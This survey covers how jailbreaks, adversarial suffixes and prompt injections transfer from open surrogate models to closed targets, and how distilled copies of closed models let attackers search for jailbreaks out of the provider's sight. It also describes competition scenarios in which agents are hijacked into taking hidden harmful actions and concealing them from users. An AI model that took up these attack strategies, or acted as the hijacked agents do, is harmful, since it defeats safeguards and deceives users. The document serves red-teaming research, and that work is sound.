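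Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, report a large difference between two surrogates. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), a basic attack that takes repeated small gradient steps and keeps the total change within a limit, here 16 out of 255 for each colour value. Attacks built on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three other ordinary classifiers on an average of 6.2% of images. Attacks built on an adversarially trained Swin-B, a newer kind of network, fooled four ordinary classifiers on an average of 78.5%. These figures are success rates over all images, not transfer rates.

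The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training because the two surrogates also have different architectures. A more specialised attack averaged 71.9% from the ordinary ResNet-50 and 95.5% from an ordinary ConvNeXt-B, so architecture or some other difference between ordinary models can matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues also warn that changes of up to 16 may damage the image enough to confuse many models, even if they share no specific weakness. An attacker may not care why the attack works, but the reason matters to a tester who wants to infer something about the target from the surrogate.

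With a limit of 4 out of 255, the advantage was much smaller. Wang and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 models, one ordinary and one adversarially trained to be robust. Attacks found on the robust model fooled the ordinary one on 5.6% of images, while attacks found on the ordinary model fooled the robust one on 0.4%. The asymmetry fits the theory of brittle features, since a robust target ignores many of the features that an attack on an ordinary model exploits. By comparison, white-box PGD fooled the ordinary model every time.

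Robust models share some weaknesses with each other. When attacks with the limit of 4 were transferred between four adversarially trained classifiers with different architectures, they succeeded on an average of 5.8% of images. That is low partly because the targets were robust, since even white-box attacks succeeded on only 14% to 42%. Transferred attacks were about a tenth to a third as successful as white-box attacks on the same target. Wang and colleagues also mapped which pixels each classifier was sensitive to. The maps for ordinary classifiers looked like noise and agreed little, while those for robust classifiers concentrated on the objects in the image, even across architectures.

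Under the same limit, attacks transferred much better between purifiers, programs that try to remove adversarial changes from an image before it reaches a classifier. Attacks built on one purifier succeeded against eight others on an average of 80.4% of images. All the purifiers fed the same classifier, which an outside attacker usually couldn't copy, so this figure probably overstates the risk to a closed system. But the shared classifier can't fully explain the transfer, because attacks built on weak purifiers transferred poorly to strong ones.

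### Same behaviour, different internals

An attack can transfer from one model to another even when the two process inputs differently internally. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical example of this in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They wanted to explain why two earlier studies had failed to transfer image jailbreaks between vision-language models, which accept both images and text, even though text jailbreaks often transfer between language models.

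Their first network turns an input *x* into a representation *φ*(*x*), a vector of *H* numbers, and computes its output as *w*·*φ*(*x*), where *w* is a fixed vector of weights. The second network rotates both the representation and the weights:

*f*₁(*x*) = *w*·*φ*(*x*), *f*₂(*x*) = (*Q*ᵀ*w*)·(*Q*ᵀ*φ*(*x*)),

where *Q* is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, and *Q*ᵀ reverses it. Rotating two vectors together doesn't change their dot product, so the networks give the same output for every input. An attack that changes *x* therefore has exactly the same effect on both. In terms of the earlier formula, their input gradients are identical and the cosine is 1.

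Suppose an attacker can add a vector *δ* directly to the representation. The first network's output changes by *w*·*δ*, and the second's changes by (*Q*ᵀ*w*)·*δ*, which equals *w*·(*Qδ*). The most effective *δ* of a given length against the first network points along *w*. This *δ* changes the second network's output by the same amount multiplied by the cosine of the angle between *w* and *Qw*.

If *Q* is random, this cosine behaves like one coordinate of a random unit vector in *H* dimensions. It averages zero, has variance 1/*H*, and for large *H* has a typical size of about √(2/(π*H*)). That is about 1.2% for *H* = 4,096, the size of the representation in several of the language models Gupta and colleagues tested. The effect has the wrong sign half the time. The chance that the cosine is larger than 10% in either direction is less than three in a billion. The typical effect halves when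 *H* quadruples. Only the chance of strong transfer falls exponentially with *H*, although Gupta and colleagues describe the size of the effect that way.

Real networks differ by more than a rotation, so Gupta and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten image classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting point, and looked for a single change that made 20 images from one class look like another. Changes to the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers that the researchers had not used to build them. Changes to internal representations rarely transferred, although some changes to an early layer did, perhaps because the networks had not yet diverged much there. Building the attack on up to seven classifiers at once did not seem to help. The 2026 conference version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, reports that representation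 attacks also failed to transfer between classifiers for ImageNet, a larger and more varied photo collection.

For language models, Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts, which are vectors that don't correspond to any words and that the attacker inserts directly in front of a request. Outsiders can't use this attack directly on a closed model because its interface normally accepts only words. The researchers optimised 80 such vectors to make a model comply with harmful requests, then inserted them into other models whose representations had the same size. Across eight models, soft prompts almost never worked on a model other than the one they were built for. However, the attacks were unreliable even on the original model, which weakens this evidence.

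Soft prompts did transfer between 13 closely related models: a small Llama 3 model and versions of it with different amounts and kinds of further training. The average cosine between the representations of any two of these models was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. Another common measure of similarity, centred kernel alignment (CKA), separated the two groups less well. It was above 0.99 for related models but also reached 0.99 for some unrelated ones. The theorem suggests this is because CKA ignores rotations. CKA would give the two networks in the mathematical example a perfect score, even though representation attacks don't transfer between them.

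The last experiments used 16 vision-language models in which a projector converts an image encoder's output into vectors for a language model. Gupta and colleagues used GCG to build text suffixes on two models at a time and tested them on the other 14. Success ranged from 0 to 100% within a single attack, and transfer seemed better between models built on the same family of language model. Image jailbreaks had failed to transfer between models of this kind, but attacks that directly optimised the projector's output vectors did transfer. The researchers conclude that each model's projector handles images in its own way, so an attack on an image behaves like an attack on a representation.

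This explanation is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it. An image is an input, so two models that computed the same function of images and text would share every image attack, however different their projectors. The failures therefore show that these models respond differently to adversarial images, and the projectors are a likely cause. The experiments also cover only models with a separate projector, and only jailbreaks meant to work on any request. Gupta and colleagues note that other researchers have transferred more specific image attacks.

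The theorem implies that successful transfer of an input attack doesn't show that two models have similar representations, because identical behaviour is enough for the attack to transfer. But the behaviour has to match on the attacked inputs, not just on ordinary ones. Tramèr and colleagues' linear and quadratic models were both accurate on ordinary digits, yet some attacks worked on only one of them. So if an auditor finds that a surrogate and a target answer ordinary questions alike, that doesn't show that the same jailbreaks will work on both.

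## Do similar or distilled language models share jailbreaks?

The theorem of Gupta and colleagues implies that an attack on the input, such as a jailbreak, transfers if two models behave alike on the attacked inputs. A tester can't check that on a closed target without sending it the attacks. Angell and colleagues looked for an indirect sign by asking whether two language models that represent harmless prompts in similar ways are also vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. They also asked whether training a surrogate to imitate the target makes it more useful. They used 20 open models, which form 380 ordered pairs of a surrogate and a target. The models came from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families and had between 500 million and 70 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model).

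### How to compare two models

Angell and colleagues compared two language models' representations by looking at which prompts each model represents as neighbours. Comparing the vectors number by number makes little sense, because they may differ in length and the same position may encode different things in each model. They took this measure of neighbours from Huh and colleagues, who used it in 2024 to argue that different models are converging on similar representations.

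Angell and colleagues ran 10,000 harmless instructions from the public Alpaca dataset through each model. For each instruction, they recorded the representation of the last token (a word or piece of a word) four-fifths of the way through the model's layers. They then drew an arrow from each instruction to the 100 others with the closest representations, producing a graph of a million arrows for each model. The similarity of two models is the number of arrows that appear in both graphs divided by the number that appear in at least one.

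Suppose there are four prompts, asking for a bread recipe, a cake recipe, a poem about cake and a poem about snow, with an arrow from each to one other prompt. In the first model, the two recipes point to each other and so do the two poems. The second model has the same arrows except that the cake poem points to the cake recipe. The graphs share three arrows and have five distinct arrows in total, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6.

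Two models with a similarity of *J* share, on average, a fraction 2*J*/(1 + *J*) of each prompt's neighbours. At a similarity of 0.5, they share about 67 of the 100. Two models that arranged the prompts at random would share about one, for a similarity of 0.005. The measure ignores rotations, so the two networks in Gupta and colleagues' example would have a similarity of 1. Ignoring rotations is appropriate because the measure is meant to predict the transfer of input attacks.

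Angell and colleagues used harmless prompts so that refusals would not affect the measure. They chose the four-fifths point because it predicted transfer best, so the relation they report is probably a little stronger than it would be in a new set of models.

### Similar models and shared jailbreaks

For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues tested how well an attack's average score on the surrogate predicted its success on the target. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of the target's ten responses scored above 0.5 on the StrongREJECT scale. They measured how well the scores predicted success with the AUROC, the fraction of success-failure pairs in which the successful attack has the higher surrogate score. Suppose three attacks succeed on the target and have average surrogate scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, while two fail and have scores of 0.5 and 0.1. The successful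 attack has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

No pair of very similar models had a low AUROC, but some pairs of dissimilar models had a high one. A tester who knows that her surrogate closely resembles the target can therefore expect its scores to be informative, while scores from a dissimilar surrogate may or may not be. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) called the overall correlation loose.

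The correlation was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that the relation strengthens with scale. But only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are successive versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Because the two directions were averaged for each pair, the six models give only 15 pairs, so there is the least evidence for the large models that most resemble commercial ones.

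The AUROC also measures only how well the surrogate ranks the attacks, not how many of them work on the target. A surrogate can have the same AUROC for a target where 1% of attacks succeed and one where 30% do. The calculation pools 33 jailbreak methods, so the AUROC, like the lift, can be high just because some methods are stronger than others.

The number of attempts matters here too, because for nearly one in five prompts, a single model's ten responses included both the lowest and highest possible scores.

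### Personas and ciphers

Some methods transfer much better than others. The final version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026), reports that persona-style jailbreaks transfer far more often than ciphers. Persona-style jailbreaks put the request in ordinary language but change its setting, for instance by presenting it as part of a story or as an expert's question. Ciphers scramble the text, such as by removing the vowels. The study's explanation is that natural-language attacks exploit representations that many models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of particular models. Angell added in his talk that adversarial suffixes also transferred less well than persona prompts, and less well than the original work on them had suggested.

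Differences in ability could also explain why ciphers transfer badly, since a cipher works only if the model can read it. In an example from Angell's talk, a model misread a request for malware with the vowels removed as a question about controlling a computer remotely, and gave harmless advice. A more capable target might have understood the request, so tests on a small surrogate can understate the danger of ciphers, even if the two models represent ordinary prompts similarly.

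*Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025) offers some evidence that jailbreaks transfer to a closed target. It used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies prompts and keeps the most effective, to develop persona prompts on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. These prompts reduced refusals by 70% on GPT-4o, a larger model from the same developer, and by 50% on the open Qwen2.5-14B, although fewer refusals don't always mean more useful answers.

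### Making a surrogate more similar

A correlation across existing models can't show that similarity causes transfer, because similar models usually have other things in common. Angell and colleagues therefore used distillation to make particular pairs of models more similar. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on answers from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B on answers from Qwen2.5 7B, and Qwen2.5 14B on answers from Gemma 2 27B. Each surrogate was somewhat smaller than its target and came from a different model family.

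Angell et al. trained the surrogate on 52,000 harmless answers from the target and 5,120 of the surrogate's own refusals. They included the refusals because further training of almost any kind tends to weaken a model's safeguards. They report that a surrogate trained without them no longer refused anything. Such a copy would be a poor surrogate, since a jailbreak might work on it only because it has no safeguards. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) describes a similar danger when a copy of a medical model is trained only on safe answers.

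One pass through the data raised the similarity between Qwen2.5 14B and Gemma 2 27B from 0.28 to 0.42. The number of each prompt's 100 neighbours that the two models agreed on rose from about 44 to about 59. In the other two pairs, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12. These are large changes, since few pairs among the original 20 models had a similarity above 0.5. Most of the rise came early in training. Distillation within a family, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into a 3-billion-parameter one, had almost no effect. Angell and colleagues suggest that there is a limit to how similar a small model can become to a larger one, and that developers have often already trained models of the same family on the same data or distilled one from another. A tester whose surrogate is already a close relative of the target may therefore gain little from distillation.

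To measure transfer, the researchers selected the attacks whose average score on the surrogate exceeded a threshold, then averaged those attacks' best scores on the target. They varied the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. With the fixed set of 10,329 attacks, distillation improved transfer in all three pairs at every threshold. Angell described the gains as perhaps a little marginal in the smaller pairs and bigger in the largest pair.

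They also built new attacks on the surrogates before and after distillation. They first disabled a surrogate's refusals internally and let it answer each harmful request, then used GCG to find a suffix that would make the intact surrogate produce that answer. Suffixes built on the distilled surrogates transferred better at every threshold, and here the gains in the larger pairs were substantial. This experiment is closer to what an attacker would do, but it covered only one kind of optimised attack. It also used the best checkpoint of each distilled model, so an attacker who can't tell which checkpoint is best may benefit slightly less from distillation.

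The transfer rate can rise without the surrogate revealing any more of the target's flaws. Suppose 100 attacks are strong on the surrogate before distillation and 40 of them work on the target. If distillation teaches the surrogate to resist 30 of the 60 that fail on the target, the transfer rate rises from 40% to 40/70, or 57%, although the tester has found no new attack. Angell gave the example of AIM, a well-known persona jailbreak that had an average score of almost 0.9 on Qwen2.5 7B but was much weaker on Llama 3.1 8B. After Qwen had learned from Llama's harmless answers, it began to refuse AIM too. This made Qwen a better guide to Llama by reducing false alarms, but it may still have missed just as many of the attacks that work on Llama.

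### The refusal direction

Overlap between neighbours gives a tester no idea which feature of a model a jailbreak exploits. For adversarial suffixes, researchers have a more specific candidate. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal in several open models depends largely on a single direction in the space of representations. To find it, one averages a model's activations over harmful prompts, does the same for harmless prompts, and subtracts:

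*v* = average over harmful prompts − average over harmless prompts.

Adding *v* to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones. Angell and colleagues used this technique to disable refusals when they built their new attacks.

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tested whether the refusal direction explains when suffixes transfer. They used GCG to find 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four open models: Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B. They then tried each of the 10,000 suffixes per model on the other 99 requests, which made 990,000 combinations per model. Most of the study concerns transfer between requests on the same model, and a smaller part concerns transfer between models.

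They calculated three quantities for each combination. Refusal connectivity is how far the request's representation lies along the refusal direction without a suffix. Suffix push is how far the suffix moves the representation back along that direction. Orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves it in all other directions. Suppose a representation has only two numbers and the refusal direction runs along the first. If the request is at (5, 1) and the suffix moves it to (2, 5), the refusal connectivity is 5, the suffix push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 4.

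Suffix push was the best predictor on every model except Vicuna. With the other quantities at their averages, a one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and by 21 to 37 on the other three models. Requests with higher refusal connectivity were harder to jailbreak on three of the models, and on Vicuna connectivity mattered more than push. When Ball and colleagues considered orthogonal shift alone, larger shifts were associated with more success on all four models. Once they accounted for the other two quantities, the effect of orthogonal shift was small, and it reversed on Vicuna and Llama 2.

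Ball and colleagues found that the similarity of two requests barely predicted whether a suffix found for one would work on the other. It explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success, while the three quantities together explained between 19% and 69%. Some suffixes even failed on the request for which GCG had found them but worked on others. A tester who has found a suffix on a surrogate should therefore also try it on the target with requests about other topics.

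To test whether the relation is causal, the researchers changed GCG so that it also rewarded suffix push. On Llama 3.2, the success rate rose from 1.38% to 2.14% at the best of six settings but fell below the original rate at two others. Rewarding orthogonal shift raised it from 1.45% to 2.65% in a much smaller test. Rewording requests to change their refusal connectivity had the expected effect, but the correlations with success were weak, at −0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2. These interventions suggest that the refusal direction affects whether jailbreaks succeed, but they didn't make weak suffixes reliable.

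The evidence on transfer between models comes from one pair. Suffixes built on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often than suffixes built on Qwen worked on Llama 3.2, which was the harder model to jailbreak. From Llama to Qwen, success correlated with much the same quantities as it did within Qwen. From Qwen to Llama, there were too few successes to find a pattern. Ball and colleagues could measure these quantities only because they had access to the models' internals. A tester can't compute the suffix push in a closed target, and the surrogate's refusal direction may not correspond to the target's.

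It is less clear whether the same mechanism explains other jailbreaks. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026), Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery extracted a direction from one class of jailbreaks and used it to weaken jailbreaks of quite different classes. They also found that effective jailbreaks made models represent a request as less harmful. Both findings suggest a common mechanism, but Angell suspects there are several. He thinks suffixes suppress the refusal direction, while persona prompts work more subtly, by setting a model's training to be helpful against its training to be harmless.

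### Other explanations for transfer

Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks transfer because models share representations rather than because of incidental flaws in safety training. But the correlation between similarity and transfer can't by itself separate the effect of shared representations from that of shared safety data. Pairs of models from the same family generally had more similar representations than pairs from different families, and a developer may well use the same safety data for a whole family.

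A listener at Angell's talk described a case in which similarity between models would not predict jailbreak transfer. A Llama model would represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, but would respond very differently to harmful requests. Angell agreed that one could construct such counterexamples, and said this was why his team had used so much data. The team found no very similar pairs with weak transfer, but all 20 of its models had undergone safety training, so the finding may not hold for a surrogate without it.

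Weaknesses can still survive considerable further training. *One Leak Away* (2025) considers an attacker who knows which pretrained model a company fine-tuned. Its method uses other models fine-tuned from the same original to find directions in the representations that are associated with attack transfer. Success on the target stayed about the same whether or not one of those models had a task similar to the target's, so the weaknesses seem to come largely from the shared pretrained model.

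Model family alone is a poor predictor of whether a jailbreak will transfer. *JailBound* (2026) used Qwen2.5 14B as the surrogate and reports average success rates of 41% on four smaller Qwen2.5 models and 35% on four Llama models. Rates for individual Llama models ranged from 24% to 50%, and the highest exceeded the rate for any of the four Qwen models. *JailBound* warns that its results don't establish that family similarity causes transfer.

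Models trained with the same recipe can still have different weaknesses. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) studied 150 models trained on 25 data recipes, with repeated training runs for each recipe. It compared the models' vulnerability to individual prompts with that of Ai2's released model OLMo 2 1B. After correction for noise, the correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.70 and averaged 0.64, which means that one model's vulnerabilities account for only about 40% of the variation in the other's. The average was only slightly higher, at 0.67, among models that followed the study's main recipe. A surrogate trained on similar data may therefore be about as vulnerable as the target overall but break on different prompts.

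The same study found that the prompts had broadly the same order of effectiveness on every model, though some models were more vulnerable overall. This fits a simpler explanation of transfer, that some attacks are strong enough to work on almost any model. Angell and colleagues include strength as one of their two factors, and it may explain why some pairs of dissimilar models had a high AUROC. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks with its own experiments, found that several methods, including PAIR, succeeded more often on the target than on the surrogate used to create the attack. It suggests that this happens when the surrogate is more capable or has better safeguards than the target, which would have little to do with how similar the models are.

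An attack's strength on a surrogate predicts transfer less reliably when the attacker has optimised the attack on that surrogate. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, argue that optimised sequences work by overfitting, exploiting details of the surrogate that other models don't share. In *JailBound*, too, prompts from the most aggressive optimisation transferred less often than prompts chosen for their effect on the surrogate's safety behaviour. These results are compatible with the finding that strong jailbreaks transfer better, because Angell and colleagues first observed it in a fixed set of attacks that hadn't been fitted to the surrogates, where a high score was more likely to reflect general strength.

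The distillation experiment rules out shared ancestry as the reason transfer improved, because the surrogate and the target came from different families and the target didn't change. With the fixed set, the attacks didn't change either. But distillation trains a surrogate to give the same answers as the target, so it changes the surrogate's behaviour as well as its representations, and matching behaviour is enough for input attacks to transfer. Similar representations may help predict whether two models will behave alike on new inputs, even if they don't cause transfer.

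The extra training might also have improved transfer for reasons unrelated to the target. The surrogates trained on thousands of refusals, which may have made them harder to jailbreak in general. Any attack that still worked on them would then be stronger than average and transfer better to every model. Another listener raised a similar doubt about the AIM result, and Angell replied that his team didn't have enough evidence to tell the possibilities apart. One could check by distilling the surrogate from a third model and measuring whether transfer to the original target improved just as much.

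### Copies of closed models

Distilled surrogates are part of older research on model extraction, which means copying a model through its answers. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, trace this research back to 2016 and group its methods by where their queries come from. Some methods generate artificial inputs, some use an existing dataset, and some adapt each query to earlier answers. The attack on MetaMind's digit classifier used adaptive queries, while Angell and colleagues used an existing dataset. Testers can copy a system's safety filters in much the same way as they copy its model.

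A tester needs a copy that shares the target's weaknesses, while extraction researchers often want one that performs as well as the target. A copy can meet one of these aims without meeting the other. Attacks made with an inaccurate copy of MetaMind's classifier still worked against the original, whereas a distilled chatbot may answer ordinary questions much as the target does but lack its safeguards.

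Angell and colleagues targeted only open models of at most 70 billion parameters, and the largest target in their distillation experiment had 27 billion. Each surrogate in that experiment was at least about two-fifths the size of its target. The size gap will probably be much larger for a tester who copies a leading commercial model, and the provider might notice the 52,000 queries even though all of them are harmless.

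In *Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Benign Data Mirroring*, Mu, He and colleagues (2024) distilled a local copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, from its answers to harmless prompts and used the copy to search for jailbreaks. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack succeeded on up to 92% of a subset of AdvBench requests. A stealthier version succeeded on 80% and sent the target an average of 1.5 detectable jailbreak attempts per request. An attacker can therefore do most of the searching where the provider can't see it.

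It is much weaker evidence that distillation improves transfer to closed models. GPT-3.5 was an easy target, and Zou and colleagues had already reached 86.6% against it without distilling a surrogate of their own. The requests differed, but the two figures make it unlikely that distillation made a large difference. Current closed models are harder to attack. In *JailBound*, which used an ordinary open surrogate, attacks transferred least often to the models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

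A tester who distils a copy of such a model also can't measure whether the copy's representations have moved closer to the target's. She could compare the two models' answers instead, as *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) does to predict how susceptible a model is to jailbreaks. But she couldn't learn from agreement on harmless questions whether the copy has the target's safeguards, because she trained the copy to refuse using its own refusals and never saw the target's. To find that out, she has to send the target at least some harmful requests.

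## How often do text attacks carry over to closed models?

In published tests, from almost none to about 90% of the text attacks that worked on an open surrogate also worked on a closed target. The rate depends on the attack method, the target and how robust the surrogate is. Adversarial suffixes have been tested the longest, starting with Zou and colleagues' successful attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023.

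### Suffix attacks then and now

Newer closed models resist suffix attacks much better than older ones. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tested GCG, the method of Zou and colleagues, and found that a single attempt succeeded on 98.3% of requests to GPT-3.5, 12.7% to GPT-4o and 1.3% to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Using every permitted attempt raised the rate for Claude Sonnet 4 only to 2%. These rates come from one study, so the fall probably reflects changes in the targets rather than a stricter way of counting. Two later suffix methods, DSN and AmpleGCG, succeeded on 88.0% and 92.3% of requests to GPT-3.5, but on only 1.7% and 3.3% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

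The choice of surrogate also matters more on newer targets. *SALSA* (2026) compares two systems that learn to generate suffixes, allowing 100 suffixes per request. Both had success rates of at least 98% on GPT-3.5. On GPT-4o, the older system's success rate depended heavily on which open models had supplied its training suffixes, and one version reached only 22%.

Suffixes also perform poorly compared with other attacks built on the same surrogate. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to build jailbreaks on Qwen3-8B, a small open model that reasons in writing before it answers. They then sent the successful prompts to two closed reasoning models, OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first three columns of figures below show the success rates they report, which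 are all consistent with a set of 150 requests. If they all refer to the same 150 requests, dividing a target's rate by the surrogate's gives the transfer rates in the last two columns.

| Method | Success on Qwen3-8B | Success on o4-mini | Success on Gemini 2.5 Flash | Transfer rate to o4-mini | Transfer rate to Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 21.3% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 9% | 13% |
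| AutoDAN | 43.3% | 16.0% | 14.7% | 37% | 34% |
| PAIR | 32.0% | 18.7% | 27.3% | 58% | 85% |
| ReNeLLM | 56.7% | 23.3% | 25.3% | 41% | 45% |
| H-CoT | 90.7% | 43.3% | 44.7% | 48% | 49% |
| AutoRAN | 90.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% | 56% | 58% |
| AGR | 96.0% | 64.0% | 71.3% | 67% | 74% |

GCG rarely works on this surrogate, and its few successes rarely transfer. AGR, the researchers' own method, trains a small network to choose how a language model should rewrite a prompt. The training rewards rewrites that make the surrogate pay less attention to harmful words in the prompt and more to harmful words in its own reasoning. AGR has the highest success rate on both closed models, but PAIR's successes transferred to Gemini more often. AGR still beats PAIR on Gemini because it finds a working prompt for nearly every request on the surrogate, although PAIR's 48 successes may also have involved easier requests.

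Results for recent closed models vary by developer. With Qwen2.5 14B as the surrogate, *JailBound* reports average success rates of 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.5, 32.9% on GPT-5.1 and 47.5% on Gemini 3 Pro. The rates were lower on the earlier GPT-4.1 (29.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (36.2%), so newer models were not always harder to attack. The decline of suffix attacks is therefore weak evidence about other jailbreaks.

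### Forty replayed conversations

Some of the highest rates on recent models come from fake conversations. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) used dialogues in which the assistant appears to have already been helping. Each dialogue ended with a harmful request and was sent whole as a single query. A language model repeatedly rewrote the dialogues, and a judge scored the answers from 0 to 5. A 4 means nearly complete instructions that a competent person could follow with modest extra work, and a 5 means a detailed guide that even a novice could use.

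The researchers searched for attacks on gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, using 50 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They took 40 conversations that had scored 5 and replayed them unchanged on five closed models:

| Target | Scored 4 or 5 | Scored 5 | Scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 (90%) | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 28 (70%) | 7 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28 (70%) | 9 | 2 |
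| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 (17.5%) | 3 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 (15%) | 2 | 25 |

With 40 attacks, the rates are imprecise. A result of 7 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 9% to 32%, and 28 out of 40 with a rate of 55% to 82%. The difference between the Claude models and the others is too large to be chance, but the difference between the two Claude models could be. The search reached the top score on only 36 of the 50 requests, so some of the 40 conversations presumably share a request, which may make the effective sample even smaller.

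The transfer rate depends heavily on the score threshold for success. All 40 conversations had scored 5, the top score, on the surrogate, but no more than 11 did on any one target. If only scores of 5 counted, the transfer rate for GPT-5 would fall from 70% to 17.5%.

The judge, gpt-oss-120B, was also the model the researchers had attacked. The search kept whatever the judge scored highly, and the same judge then scored the targets' answers, so any kind of answer it overrates could count as a success on both the attacked model and the targets. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues left checks by people and other judges to future work.

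They also don't report how the closed models respond to the final requests without the fake conversation. On gpt-oss-120B, the original HarmBench requests never scored 4 or more when sent directly. But the attack also rewords the request, and the reworded final message scored at least 4 in 48% of cases when sent alone. Putting the whole text into one message raised this to 72%, and presenting it as a conversation raised it to 90%. If the closed models behave similarly, a good part of the transfer comes from the softer wording of the request.

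The researchers also took conversations that succeeded against one of four open models and replayed them on the others. The table below lists the models from most to least vulnerable on average across the study's five attack methods. Each figure is the share of replayed conversations that scored at least 4 on the new model.

| Attacks found on | Tried on Qwen3 8B | Tried on Llama 3.1 70B | Tried on gpt-oss-20B | Tried on gpt-oss-120B |
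|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | – | 64% | 16% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | – | 8% | 6% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 70% | – | 24% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 70% | 46% | 72% | – |

Only 2% of the attacks found on Qwen3 8B worked on gpt-oss-120B, while 70% of those found on gpt-oss-120B worked on Qwen3 8B. The target's robustness explains the pattern better than its size does. Attacks from Qwen3 8B did much better on the 70-billion-parameter Llama than on the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss, and in the first three rows, the success rate falls steadily as the target becomes more robust. The last row is an exception, perhaps because gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B belong to the same family.

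### The prompt-injection competition

The same pattern appeared in a much larger test of indirect prompt injection. Dziemian and colleagues analysed a public competition in which 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. The 41 scenarios involved agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing email contains an instruction to mark an important deadline notice as read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid this from the user in its reply. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

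For the transfer test, the researchers sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, for a total of 2,679. They ran each attack once on the 13 original models and two additional ones, but left out the computer scenarios for models that can't process images. Few of the attacks came from the robust models, with 44 from Opus 4.5 compared with 344 from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

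The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. With so few attacks, each of these rates could be off by 10 to 15 percentage points. Attacks from Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked 12% to 69% of the time. Attacks from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4 worked more than 10% of the time on every other model except Opus 4.5, where they worked 1% to 5% of the time. Attacks from Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models, but 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and 0% on Opus 4.5. There were 276 Qwen3 VL attacks, so a rate that rounds to 0% means at most one of them worked on Opus 4.5.

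The researchers also reran attacks on the models where they had first succeeded. At least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models, with similar rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. Attacks from Opus 4.5 therefore worked on many other models about as reliably as one could expect, given that many attacks fail when repeated on the same model.

These rerun rates also imply that other models' attacks rarely worked on Opus 4.5. Of the 2,679 attacks, 2.5% succeeded on it, or about 67. If at least 22 of those were repeat successes from its own 44 attacks, then at most about 45 of the other 2,635 (1.7%) succeeded.

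Dziemian and colleagues warn that participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others, which may inflate measured transfer. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models, all presenting the situation as a simulation with a fake control panel. When people reuse a template across models like this, the attacks collected from each model are not independent discoveries.

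The competition also differed from real use. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause. The organisers asked some providers to turn off their filters, so the results describe the models rather than the products with filters on. The results come from an early round, and the organisers have since repeated the competition several times, through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

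The software that runs the agent can matter as much as the model. *INFUSE* (2026) took 456 successful attacks on one coding-agent program and replayed them on two others, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same model and task. Only 102 (22.4%) worked again. A low transfer rate between two deployed agents may therefore come from differences between the programs, even if their models share every weakness.

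### Why attacks transfer better from robust models

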